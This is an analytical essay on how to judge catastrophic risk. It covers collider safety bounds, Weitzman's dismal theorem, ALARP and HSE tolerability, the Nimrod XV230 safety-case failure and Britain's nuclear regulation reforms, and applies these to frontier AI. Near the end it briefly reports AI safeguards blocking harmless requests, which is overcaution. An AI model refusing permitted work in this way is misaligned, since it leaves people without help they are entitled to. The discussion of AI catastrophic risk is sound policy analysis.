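One feared disaster was a collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state. About 10⁴⁷ comparable natural collisions had occurred without any sign of harm, which put the risk of such a collapse from RHIC below about 2 in 10³⁶. Strangelets were harder to rule out. A strangelet from a cosmic ray would hit the Moon at high speed and might break up, while one from a collider could be moving slowly enough to survive. Depending on what the physicists assumed about this, the upper limit they derived from the Moon's survival ranged from 1 in 50 billion to 1 in 100,000 over RHIC's ten years. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz instead used the observed rate of exploding stars and put the limit at 1 in 50 million.

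### Kent's arithmetic

Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist, thought these figures were far less reassuring than people took them to be. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied each one by the 6 billion people then alive. A 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone means 120 expected deaths, and a 1 in 100,000 chance means 60,000. Most people would think that risking many lives is at least as bad as losing the expected number for certain. Kent therefore asked whether the government would have authorised RHIC if the experiment were certain to kill 120 members of the public, and thought it clearly would not. De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

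The first version of the Brookhaven review said that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, the physicists withdrew such remarks and wrote that they would not try to decide what limit was acceptable. As far as Kent knew, the laboratory never sought new authorisation based on the revised text.

Kent stressed that these figures were upper limits, not estimates. If current physics is right, the true risk is zero. He was testing only the claim that the limits were reassuring enough by themselves, so he asked whether anyone would run RHIC if the true risk were as high as the limit. His calculation refutes that claim but does not show that RHIC was dangerous.

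Kent derived an acceptable level of extinction risk from Britain's rules for disposing of solid radioactive waste, which did not allow a risk above 1 in a million a year of an event that might typically kill about five people. Allowing the same expected number of deaths from human extinction gives a maximum risk of about 1 in 10¹⁵ a year. The result depends heavily on the choice of standard. HSE's criterion line of 2001, extended to the world's population, would allow a risk more than a thousand times higher. Neither standard was meant for this purpose.

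Others at the laboratories had discussed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, roughly 1 in a billion a year. Kent replied that an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that far more people die naturally. The only earlier figure he knew of for an acceptable risk came from Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime atomic bomb project, who reportedly said he would have stopped the first test if the chance of destroying the world had been above three in a million. Hans Bethe, who worked on the underlying physics, thought Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head".

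Kent accepted that his approach left out the benefits of the research, but pointed out that benefits can justify a risk without making it negligible. HSE draws much the same distinction between tolerable and acceptable risks. Brookhaven had claimed that the risk was negligible, so it never had to argue that the knowledge was worth the risk. Kent wanted society to agree on limits well before any such experiment, with help from experts who had no stake in the result.

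### When the argument itself may be wrong

A very low probability estimate is only as reliable as the reasoning behind it. Kent warned in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that even a one in a million chance of error is "alarmingly high" when the aim is to rule out global catastrophe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) later expressed this warning as a formula in *Probing the Improbable*.

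Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. A safety report gives P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. The public needs P(X), the probability of catastrophe whether or not the argument is sound. Either the argument is sound or it is not, so the total is the sum of the two cases:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and the chance of catastrophe if it does is also 1 in 1,000. The case where the argument is sound contributes just under one in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed contributes one in a million (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). The total is about a thousand times higher than the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error.

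The formula also works when a report says that catastrophe is impossible. The first term is then zero, but the second is unchanged.

Serious errors are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all were examined as closely as those in the top journals. The argument based on exploding stars had around 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step gives about a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere in the argument. Experts have also made errors when the stakes were high. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and killed one of the boat's crew.

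The case for RHIC also contained a flaw. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because even if most planets were destroyed, anyone able to ask the question would be living on one that survived. They corrected for this using the Earth's age relative to other planets and found that the risk was below 1 in a trillion a year, so the case's conclusion still held.

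The weak point of the formula is P(X|not A), because nobody knows what would happen if the argument failed. A flawed proof that something is safe doesn't make it dangerous. In the example above, that one number determines the answer:

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | About 2 in a billion |
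| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

A claimed probability of one in a billion could still be correct, but the formula shows that it needs support from a second argument, about what happens if the first one fails.

Physicists provided something like this for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a more powerful machine at the European laboratory CERN. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes on Earth. For slow-moving black holes, they drew on a study by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, who argued first that any black hole would quickly evaporate. If it did not, it should keep an electric charge, so those made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago. If both arguments failed, either a black hole would grow too slowly to matter,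 or black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Ord and colleagues praised this structure but thought it insufficient. For illustration, they supposed that the LHC could go ahead if it caused no more than 1,000 expected deaths, and that its safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong. The chance of disaster if the argument was wrong would then have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no good grounds for such confidence. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano had spoken of probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁰, far smaller than the chance of a mistake in almost any argument. The LHC has since run safely, which is evidence against a high risk but little evidence against a risk of one in a million.

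A second argument helps most when it does not share assumptions with the first. Kent noted that the evidence from the Moon relied on some of the same physics as the theoretical case, so one error could weaken both. A common fault can disable several safeguards in a nuclear plant in the same way.

This correction matters only for very low estimates. A small chance of error might raise a reported risk of 10% to 10.001%. An AI developer who claims a risk of one in a billion therefore needs a far more reliable argument than one who admits to one in a hundred.

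### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Kent, and Ord and colleagues, could use the number of people alive as a minimum figure for the loss. Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, asked what happens to cost-benefit analysis when nobody can say how large the loss might be. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) is mainly about global warming, but its list of other possible disasters includes strangelets and "runaway computer systems".

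Economists usually assume that losing a pound hurts more when people are poorer. One common formula sets a society's wellbeing at −1/C, where C is its consumption relative to today's level. Wellbeing falls from −1 to −10 if consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, and to −100 if it falls to a hundredth.

Suppose the chance of the first disaster is 1 in 100 and the chance of the second is 1 in 1,000. Probability times harm is 0.1 for both. If every further tenfold fall in consumption is ten times less likely than the one before, each adds another 0.1, and the total grows without limit. If each disaster is instead 100 times less likely than the one before, they add 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, and the total stays below 0.112. The total's growth depends on whether the probability of a disaster falls faster than its severity rises.

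Weitzman argued that ignorance makes the probability of a disaster fall too slowly as its severity rises. If economic growth follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution and analysts know how widely it varies, extreme disasters are so unlikely that the total expected harm is finite. But analysts have to estimate the variation from limited data, and allowing for errors in that estimate makes extreme outcomes more likely, which gives the distribution a "fat tail". More data reduces the problem, but no finite amount removes it.

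In his model, the amount of present consumption that people would give up for one guaranteed extra unit in the future is:

β × E[C^−η]

Here β discounts the future, η measures how strongly people dislike risk (2 in the example above), and E means the average over all possible futures. Weitzman's "dismal theorem" states that this amount has no upper limit, on three main assumptions:

- Each lost unit of consumption hurts much more as consumption approaches zero.
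- Analysts do not know how widely outcomes vary, and nothing they knew beforehand firmly rules out extreme variation.
- Consumption can fall arbitrarily close to zero.

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who pioneered the economics of climate change, rejected Weitzman's broader conclusions. Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations do not meet. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, gave the example of an asteroid that humanity could deflect for $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's assumptions, people would pay this sum however small the chance of a collision, even 1 in 10 to the power of a million. Real societies would not, so Nordhaus thought it more realistic to treat the loss of all consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad, in which case the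 theorem no longer holds. He also showed that even with a fat tail, the expected loss can be finite if the tail is only moderately fat or people are only moderately averse to risk.

Nordhaus added that the theorem does not compare policies. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, their huge expected loss would be no reason to choose one policy over another.

Weitzman accepted that nobody would pay an infinite amount, but replied in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (Weitzman, 2009) that removing the infinity leaves a very large number whose size depends on details nobody can check. An example from his original paper shows how sensitive the answer is. He set a minimum level of consumption by assuming a value for the survival of civilisation, expressed as a multiple of yearly consumption per person. With a multiple of 1,000, people would give up 83% of their consumption to avoid a 1 in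 200 chance of the end of life, but with a multiple of 100, roughly the usual value for one person's life, they would give up 33%.

Nordhaus is right that the infinite result comes from the assumptions, but a finite answer may be no more reliable, as Weitzman argues. HSE's cost test always gives a finite answer because it multiplies a finite number of deaths by a finite value for each. Any claim that ALARP can deal with infinite severity therefore depends on someone first choosing those two figures.

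### The ALARP formula at world scale

A precaution that reduced the chance of human extinction by one in a million would save 8,200 expected lives (8.2 billion people alive × 1/1,000,000). At £2 million per life, the illustrative value in the chemical plant example, the benefit is £16.4 billion. With a disproportion factor of 10, a company could refuse the precaution only if it cost more than £164 billion.

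The result depends on whose lives the regulator counts. A British regulator that considered only the country's roughly 69 million residents would find 69 expected lives and a benefit of £138 million, less than a hundredth of the total. A country that values only its own people has no reason to demand the full amount.

HSE's limits on individual risk would miss most of this harm. HSE regards a 1 in a million annual risk of death to an individual as broadly acceptable, but an extinction risk of that size means 8,200 expected deaths a year. At HSE's upper limit for the public, 1 in 10,000 a year, the expected toll would be 820,000.

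Extinction would also prevent all future lives. If the population otherwise stayed at 8.2 billion and people lived for 80 years, about 102 million people would be born each year. The benefit of the same precaution then depends on how many future people the analyst includes, and whether they are given less weight than people alive today.

| Lives counted | Expected lives saved | Value at £2 million each |
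|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 8,200 | £16.4 billion |
| Also all future births, discounted at 1.5% a year | 15,000 | £30 billion |
| Also births over the next 1,000 years, with no discount | 111,000 | £221 billion |
| Kent's estimate for the next billion years, with no discount | 100 billion | £200,000 trillion |

Counting future generations nearly doubles the benefit at HSE's discount rate of 1.5%. Without a discount, Kent's assumption of 10 billion people living 100 years each for a billion years produces a sum roughly 2,000 times the world's yearly output. The cost test could then never justify refusing a precaution. Britain's guidelines on radioactive waste favoured equal treatment by giving future people at least as much protection as people alive at the time. But never being born is not obviously the same kind of loss as dying, and Kent admitted it is hard to say who suffers the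 loss when someone is never born.

Many precautions would also delay something useful. Suppose a developer could achieve the same reduction in risk by holding back a model for a year, but the delay would cost the world £50 billion in lost output and postpone medical treatments that would have saved 10,000 lives.

If the analyst treats those deaths as a cost of £20 billion, the total cost is £70 billion, about 4.3 times the benefit to people alive now. The developer must delay if the disproportion factor is 10, but not if it is 3. If the analyst instead subtracts the lives lost from the lives saved, as HSE does when a measure moves risk between groups, the delay loses 1,800 more lives than it saves, so it has no safety benefit. Counting future generations at the discounted rate changes this to a net gain of about 5,000 lives. But HSE subtracts dangers that a precaution creates, and it is unclear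 whether a postponed cure counts as one.

### What economists would pay

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argued in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023) that governments do not need to value distant generations at all to justify spending heavily on preventing catastrophes. They proposed American programmes against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, which they expected to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. If such a catastrophe would kill all of the roughly 330 million Americans, the programmes would save 330,000 expected lives at about $1.2 million each. American agencies commonly spend several times as much to prevent one death.

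Shulman and Thornley thought that giving full weight to all future people could require extreme sacrifices that voters would reject. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis avoids this problem and still supports spending far more than governments have spent. Its weakness here is that the estimated reduction of 0.1 points is a judgement rather than a measurement. If the true reduction were 0.01 points, each life saved would cost about $12 million and the programmes would be hard to justify on these grounds.

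Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, put the benefits of AI into the same calculation. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he supposed that advanced AI would raise consumption by 10% a year but carry a 1% chance of extinction in each year of use. A year of life is initially worth six times a year's consumption, so the expected loss of life from a year of AI is equivalent to 6% of consumption. This is less than the 10% gain, so society should start using AI. As people grow richer, a year of life becomes more valuable relative to consumption, and they should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

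How long society should use AI depends on η, the measure of risk aversion in Weitzman's formula. If η is 1, society should use AI for 40 years. Consumption would rise about 55-fold, but the chance of extinction along the way would be 33%. If η is 2, extra wealth matters less to people who are already comfortable, so society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total extinction risk of about 4%.

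Jones found that people would accept much more risk if AI also helped them live longer. If it halved the death rate, the acceptable chance of extinction could be around 25% to 30% even when η is 2 or more, because AI could save lives as well as end them. That figure relies on giving much more weight to people already alive, who would gain the extra years, than to the generations who might never exist.

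HSE's framework would not allow this trade, because a 1% yearly chance of death is 100 times its upper limit for the public. Jones calculated what would maximise total wellbeing, and his model has no upper limit on risk that applies regardless of the gain.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones noted that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of a year's output during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. At the usual value of about $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's yearly output per head. In most versions of his model, the best policy was to spend at least 1% of national output each year on reducing AI risk, even when the model gave no weight to future generations. The amount depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk, and there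 is little evidence about that.

### Avoiding the worst case

Unlike all these calculations, the maximin rule does not need a probability. It chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Maximin* (2020) that this is generally a terrible way to make regulations, but that it can make sense in special circumstances. The clearest case is when regulators cannot assign probabilities and one option could end in catastrophe. Even then, Sunstein was wary of the rule if avoiding the catastrophe would be very expensive or would sacrifice very large gains. He pointed out that a new technology may also have a small or unknown chance of producing a "miracle", and that maximin gives this no weight.

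Without such conditions the rule can forbid almost anything. The economist John Harsanyi observed in 1975 that anyone who followed it consistently could never cross a street, because a car might hit them. Weitzman worried that his own theorem, if people took it too literally, might "freeze all progress".

Ord and colleagues answered a similar objection, that no one can rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. There is no plausible way for this to happen, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be disastrous, and the two possibilities cancel out. HSE's condition for taking a precautionary approach would also exclude the pencil. Kent thought it too early to assume that strict limits on extinction risk would stop progress. More research before RHIC started could have considerably reduced the upper limit on its risk, though it would have caused some delay.

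Writers who apply this reasoning to AI say that its risks are much easier to take seriously than the risk from a falling pencil. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the objection about tiny probabilities does not apply, because the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". Those figures come from expert judgement rather than long accident records, but the paper points out that many risk decisions have to rely on such evidence. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, go further and argue that international law already obliges states to act. They rely on the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against serious and irreversible harm.

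Regulators with a duty to act must still decide which action to take. Under the maximin rule, they choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If building a powerful AI system could lead to extinction and never building it could not, maximin rules out building it, however small the risk and however large the benefits. But if the system might also prevent an engineered pandemic that would otherwise kill everyone, both options have the same worst outcome. Maximin then gives no reason to prefer either, and regulators need at least a rough idea of which is more likely to end in disaster.

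## What went wrong in practice, 2006 to 2026

The framework can fail even when a hazard has a known worst case and engineers have decades of records. Britain's Ministry of Defence relied on a document full of errors when it called a fatal fire hazard tolerable. According to a review for the prime minister, Britain's nuclear companies made the opposite mistake and paid for safeguards that achieved almost nothing.

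### A fire hazard called tolerable

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had met a hot-air duct in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The fuel most likely came from an overflow during refuelling. The aircraft's design allowed fuel to reach the duct, and *MASSC Issue 3*, a military manual on aircraft safety cases, notes that quite possibly no part of the aircraft had broken.

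Since 2002 the ministry had required every military aircraft to have a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the aircraft was acceptably safe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did most of the work on the Nimrod safety case between 2001 and 2005, and the ministry's Nimrod project team completed it. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, investigated the loss of Nimrod XV230 for the government, which published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In its summary, reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident.

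BAE's engineers had listed the danger from the duct as Hazard H73 but never properly assessed it. They left 40% of all the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", many with only a vague note recommending further work. Haddon-Cave found that BAE deliberately kept the scale of the unfinished work from its customer at the handover in 2004. The project team did not read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved them without reading any. The project team then had to deal with the unfinished hazards and classed H73 as "tolerable".

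The safety case also contained false statements that made a fire look unlikely or easy to control:

- It listed a fire detection and suppression system in the compartment, where neither existed.
- It described the duct as hot only while the engines were starting, but crews routinely used it throughout a flight.
- It relied on insulation to keep the duct's surface cooler, but the insulation had gaps and was in poor condition in places.
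- It put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours. Couplings had leaked about 30 times a year in 1988, and by 2006 operational aircraft had a leak every fortnight.

Aircrew could have corrected the Nimrod safety case's claim about the duct, and mechanics could have corrected its claim about leaks. But few people at the aircraft's home base knew the safety case existed.

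Haddon-Cave traced much of this carelessness to a belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed. The manufacturers had fitted the original duct in about 1969, extended the hot-air system in about 1979 and added permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989, so the aircraft had flown with all three features for only about half of those 30 years. The RAF had also begun to use it more heavily in the late 1990s.

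HSE's sense of "tolerable" requires that a risk be controlled and reduced, and nobody was doing either for H73. The supposed controls did not exist, and the ministry failed to act on a warning in November 2004, when a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod. The project team used "tolerable" as a category for closing an entry in a list. A reader could not tell from the word alone whether anyone had done the work it requires.

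### Writing for the regulator

In 2017 Haddon-Cave, by then a judge, took these lessons to the nuclear industry. His *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* described a culture of "paper safety" in which consultants produced long, glossy documents that gave people a false sense of security. Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints about railway safety cases during his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash, several years before the Nimrod was lost.

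Haddon-Cave still thought safety cases were invaluable when people used them to help them think. He wanted the ministry to rename them "risk cases", so that authors would look for reasons an aircraft might be unsafe instead of trying to prove it safe. He also wanted the armed forces to write them themselves, keep them short, and get help from the people who fly and repair the aircraft.

He drew on a list of common traps by Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York. One is the "apologetic" safety case, which engineers write after the design is final. If they then discover a serious flaw, a redesign may cost too much, so they look for reasons why the flaw does not matter.

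Haddon-Cave also complained that many safety cases cost far more than the risks they addressed justified. A company can therefore spend too much on proving something is safe and still miss the main danger. Eight years after his speech, the government's reviewer made a similar complaint about the nuclear industry.

### Safeguards out of proportion

In 2025 the prime minister asked the economist John Fingleton to lead a review of nuclear regulation. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) reported that Britain had become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects, and blamed regulation for much of the decline. It praised the industry's safety record but found that companies and regulators often made decisions out of proportion to the risk.

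Two of his examples come from the regulators' assessment of a Japanese reactor design, the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor. Like others of its type, its spent fuel pool was high in the building. Some inspectors objected, citing as good practice a rule that limited lifts to 30 centimetres at Sizewell B, a different kind of reactor. They raised several alternatives, including a ramp that needed a structure 230 metres long, but some of these would have increased the risk. After much delay and expense, the regulator accepted the original design.

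The designers also added high-efficiency filters to parts of the ventilation system. Fingleton called this change expensive and said that it reduced emissions by only a ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. He did not give the cost, but the legal test shows how little the benefit was worth. If he meant the public's limit of 1 millisievert (mSv) a year, the filters spared a neighbour 0.0001 mSv. At the usual estimate of 5 deaths per 100,000 people for each millisievert, that lowers the person's risk by 5 in a billion. For 10,000 neighbours over 60 years, the filters would prevent:

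0.000000005 × 10,000 × 60 = 0.003 deaths

Valuing each prevented death at an illustrative £2 million, and doubling that for cancer as HSE once did, gives a benefit of £12,000. Even with a disproportion factor of 10, the law would not have required the company to spend more than £120,000.

So the gross disproportion test would probably have excused the filters if anyone had applied it. Fingleton found that companies rarely did. Most argued in words that a risk was ALARP, and few compared costs with benefits. They often thought it easier to add a safeguard than to challenge an inspector. Regulators sometimes said that a proposal was not good enough without saying what would be, and they rarely told a company it had gone too far. When the Atomic Weapons Establishment did argue for less onerous earthquake protection at a new facility, it saved about £94 million and nine months.

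Good practice can also become stricter without any new evidence of danger. If one company adds a safeguard, inspectors may then expect it from the next, and designers who lack the expertise to justify a different approach copy it. The British Safety Council's *A new path for nuclear* offers a simpler explanation, that the industry pushes ALARP to its limit because of how severe people think a nuclear failure would be.

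Fingleton's evidence has limits. He did not publish the submissions behind his case studies, so that people would speak openly, and individual cases cannot show how much ALARP adds to the cost of a power station. One of his most striking figures, £700 million for fish protection at Hinkley Point C, is a cost of protecting wildlife, not of ALARP. His brief was to speed up nuclear projects, and he took the government's commitment to nuclear power as given. But the reactor examples are specific, and they fit the companies' earlier complaint that they could not tell when they had supplied enough evidence.

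### The dose target of 0.02 millisieverts

Fingleton's clearest example of excess was a number. The nuclear regulator, ONR, has a basic safety objective of 0.02 mSv a year for anyone living near a site that is operating normally. The figure comes from dividing HSE's broadly acceptable risk by the estimated risk from each millisievert:

(1 in 1,000,000) ÷ (5 in 100,000 per mSv) = 0.02 mSv

The average person in Britain receives about 2.6 mSv a year from all sources, according to the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026). That is 130 times the target, and nearly all of it comes from natural radiation and medical procedures. People in Cornwall, where the ground gives off more radon gas, receive about 8.3 mSv. A transatlantic flight adds about 0.08 mSv, four times the yearly target.

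These comparisons show that the target is very low, but not that it is wrong. Kent's reply to the asteroid test applies here too, since a larger natural danger does not excuse an imposed one. By the same estimate, 2.6 mSv gives a person a yearly risk of about 1 in 7,700, above HSE's upper limit for the risk to the public from an industrial plant. If natural radiation set the standard, a nuclear site could expose its neighbours to a risk that HSE would call intolerable.

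Fingleton's stronger argument rests on the finding that companies treat ONR's objectives as goals to design for. Defenders of the target say it only tells inspectors when to stop asking questions, but ONR also describes its objectives as reflecting "modern standards and expectations". In 2006 estimates of the risk had barely changed, but the regulator lowered its dose objectives because the industry's average doses had fallen, so companies that performed well made the target stricter for everyone.

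He also compared the target with international practice. ICRP recommends a planning limit for the public of no more than 0.3 mSv a year from a single source, and operators in Canada and Japan typically use 0.1 to 0.3 mSv. This comparison is less direct, because a planning limit is the largest dose a site should plan to add, while ONR's objective marks the point where scrutiny ends.

### Six recommendations and the government's reply

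Recommendations 5 to 10 of Fingleton's 47 concern risk and proportion. The government accepted all 47 in principle in November 2025 and published its plans in March 2026.

| No. | Fingleton's proposal | The government's plan |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Companies should write safety cases for their own use, not to win approval | Short, practical safety cases that companies own and understand |
| 6 | Ministers should define tolerable risk for nuclear work, and normally treat broadly acceptable risks as ALARP | An expert panel to define the terms by June 2026 |
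| 7 | Regulators should review their numerical targets and make their guidance less prescriptive | New guidance in December 2026 |
| 8 | The law should ask what is proportionate instead of what is grossly disproportionate | A legal definition of "grossly disproportionate", with final changes intended by the end of 2026 |
| 9 | Defence and decommissioning should each manage risk across all their sites together | The Ministry of Defence and the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority to take charge |
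| 10 | Companies should stop applying nuclear standards to ordinary hazards on nuclear sites | Support for companies and regulators to change their arrangements |

Fingleton's Recommendation 6 would change the duty itself. The duty now applies even in the broadly acceptable region, but under the proposal a company could normally stop reducing risk there unless there were "strong and compelling reasons" to continue. This would save effort on trivial risks, but it could also excuse a company from fitting a cheap and effective safeguard. The effect would depend largely on whether regulators counted societal risk as a compelling reason.

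The government left the definitions to the panel but ruled out changing the tolerability framework, the legal dose limits or the model that links radiation dose to risk. The target of 0.02 mSv follows from that model and HSE's figure of 1 in a million, so the panel has little room to change it. The panel could define a higher broadly acceptable risk for nuclear sites than HSE uses elsewhere, or keep HSE's figure and advise inspectors to apply it less rigidly.

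In recommendation 8, Fingleton asked the government to drop gross disproportion, which he said other countries do not use, but the government intends to keep the term and define it. Fingleton wanted companies to weigh the hazard, its likelihood, the possible harm and the cost of the precaution, and to consider whether the precaution might prevent a desirable activity. Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk* links his proposal to Lord Mance's criticism of gross disproportion in the Supreme Court.

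The difference could decide real cases. In the earlier chemical plant example, the company had to install a shutdown system that cost about six times its benefit. If "proportionate" came to mean that cost should not exceed benefit, the company could refuse. Ministers told Parliament that they would clarify the law "without reducing protections for workers or the public". They could keep that promise by defining the bias towards safety more precisely, but it is hard to see how they could keep it if they removed the bias altogether.

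Lawyers have questioned the direction of the reforms. 39 Essex Chambers' *A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026) argues that describing caution as inefficiency shifts the baseline for judging what is proportionate, and warns that closer direction from ministers could weaken the regulator's independence. Another article from the same barristers' chambers, *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*, predicts that risks that would now stop a licence application may in future be seen as acceptable. Fingleton answers that deciding how much risk society should accept is a political judgement, which regulators had to make only because governments had not.

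### Progress by the end of 2026

ONR's *Experts attend inaugural nuclear regulatory reform oversight panel* (2026) records that an advisory panel under the nuclear minister, Lord Vallance, had met for the first time by July 2026 to oversee the whole programme. The expert panel on tolerable risk, whose report was due by June, is a separate body.

The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, assessed the reforms in September and found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations, according to Wangmo (2026), *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, in the trade magazine Utility Week. Key clarifications, including the risk definitions, were more than 90 days late.

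ONR went ahead with its own part of the work and on 27 July opened a consultation on new Safety Assessment Principles, which contain its numerical targets. Its notice, reposted by nuclear-news as *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026), gave 18 September as the closing date and December as the expected date for the final version. The consultation therefore closed while the definitions meant to guide the new principles were still outstanding. If the panel later changes the meaning of "broadly acceptable", ONR may have to revise its targets again.

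On 30 September ONR also published a policy on how its inspectors use relevant good practice. In it, ONR emphasises that good practice is a regulatory concept that the law does not prescribe, and that inspectors may look to industries other than nuclear. The policy responds to Fingleton's complaint that companies treated guidance as rules, although a new policy alone will not lead a company to challenge an inspector.

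HSE is republishing the tolerability framework as web pages without changing its principles, and is separately reviewing its own ALARP guidelines. If ministers define the terms only for nuclear work, "tolerable" could come to mean something different for a reactor than for a chemical works.

### The American proposal

In July 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission went further, proposing to drop the rule that radiation doses must be "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), which the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation considers broadly equivalent to ALARP. A presidential order on reforming the commission had already signalled a move away from the rule.

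The dispute is partly about what low doses of radiation do to people. Regulators generally assume that risk rises in proportion to dose, with no safe threshold, so every reduction brings some benefit. Critics say this assumption exaggerates the danger of low doses and that a threshold exists. If they are right, reducing doses below the threshold saves nobody. ICRP admits the effects of low doses are uncertain, but it and the British authorities still regard the assumption as the best available basis for protection.

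Even if there is a threshold, regulators should not necessarily rely on dose limits alone. When British law allowed radiation workers 50 mSv a year, the average dose at power stations was usually below 2 mSv. A company that only had to respect the limit could have exposed its workers to at least 25 times that average. Fingleton's examples support enforcing the cost test, which already excuses companies from measures with a negligible benefit. They are much weaker evidence for removing the duty to go below the limit.

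### Which mistake AI developers are likelier to make

Fingleton attributes the excess to how the nuclear industry works. Many of its companies are close to monopolies, so they have little financial reason to cut costs or argue with a regulator whose permission they need to build and operate. Regulators and companies are punished for failure but not rewarded for success, so an unnecessary safeguard is the safer choice for both.

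Few of these conditions apply to frontier AI. A developer that holds back a model loses revenue and may fall behind its rivals. Developers also make most of the decisions about catastrophic risk themselves. Their position is closer to that of the Nimrod project team, which judged the safety of an aircraft the RAF was already using, while the ministry's logistics organisation was trying to cut its costs by 20% in five years. False assurance is therefore the more likely mistake, although this conclusion is based on incentives and not on evidence of any company's conduct.

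In both the Nimrod programme and Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, people relied on a barrier that was not there. The Nimrod lacked the fire suppression system they assumed it had, and the tests were mistakenly connected to the internet. But Anthropic disclosed its error and later raised its published estimate of risk, whereas BAE concealed the hazards it had left unresolved. A developer that publishes bad news about its models gives outsiders a chance to challenge its judgement, which nobody outside the Nimrod programme had.

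AI developers can also be too cautious. For example, Anthropic's safeguards have blocked harmless requests. But blocking a few requests costs a company much less than withholding a model, so a developer may be strict about minor risks and still too optimistic about the gravest ones. Haddon-Cave saw this in military safety cases, which gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones.

Regulation could change the incentives. If an AI regulator had to approve every release, and took the blame for accidents but not for delays, its inspectors would have the same reasons as ONR's to keep asking for more safeguards. Developers might then add them to satisfy the inspectors, whether or not they made a catastrophe less likely.

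## Proposals to set risk limits for frontier AI, since 2024

An inspector or chief executive deciding whether to approve the release of an AI model needs to know how much risk is too much. At a government summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable". HSE uses the same word for the top region of its triangle, but the promise let companies define their thresholds by a model's capabilities instead of a probability of harm. A month later, Koessler and colleagues set out the first full proposal for limiting the risk itself. They had found only passing discussion of the idea in earlier AI research.

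### Limits on risk and limits on capability

A risk threshold is a limit stated as a likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a regulator might say that an AI system must not raise the chance of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. A capability threshold is a limit on what a model can do, such as give useful instructions for obtaining a biological weapon, before its developer must add safeguards. Some laws also set thresholds for the computing power used to train a model. Computing power is easy to measure but is a poor indicator of harm, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out models for closer study.

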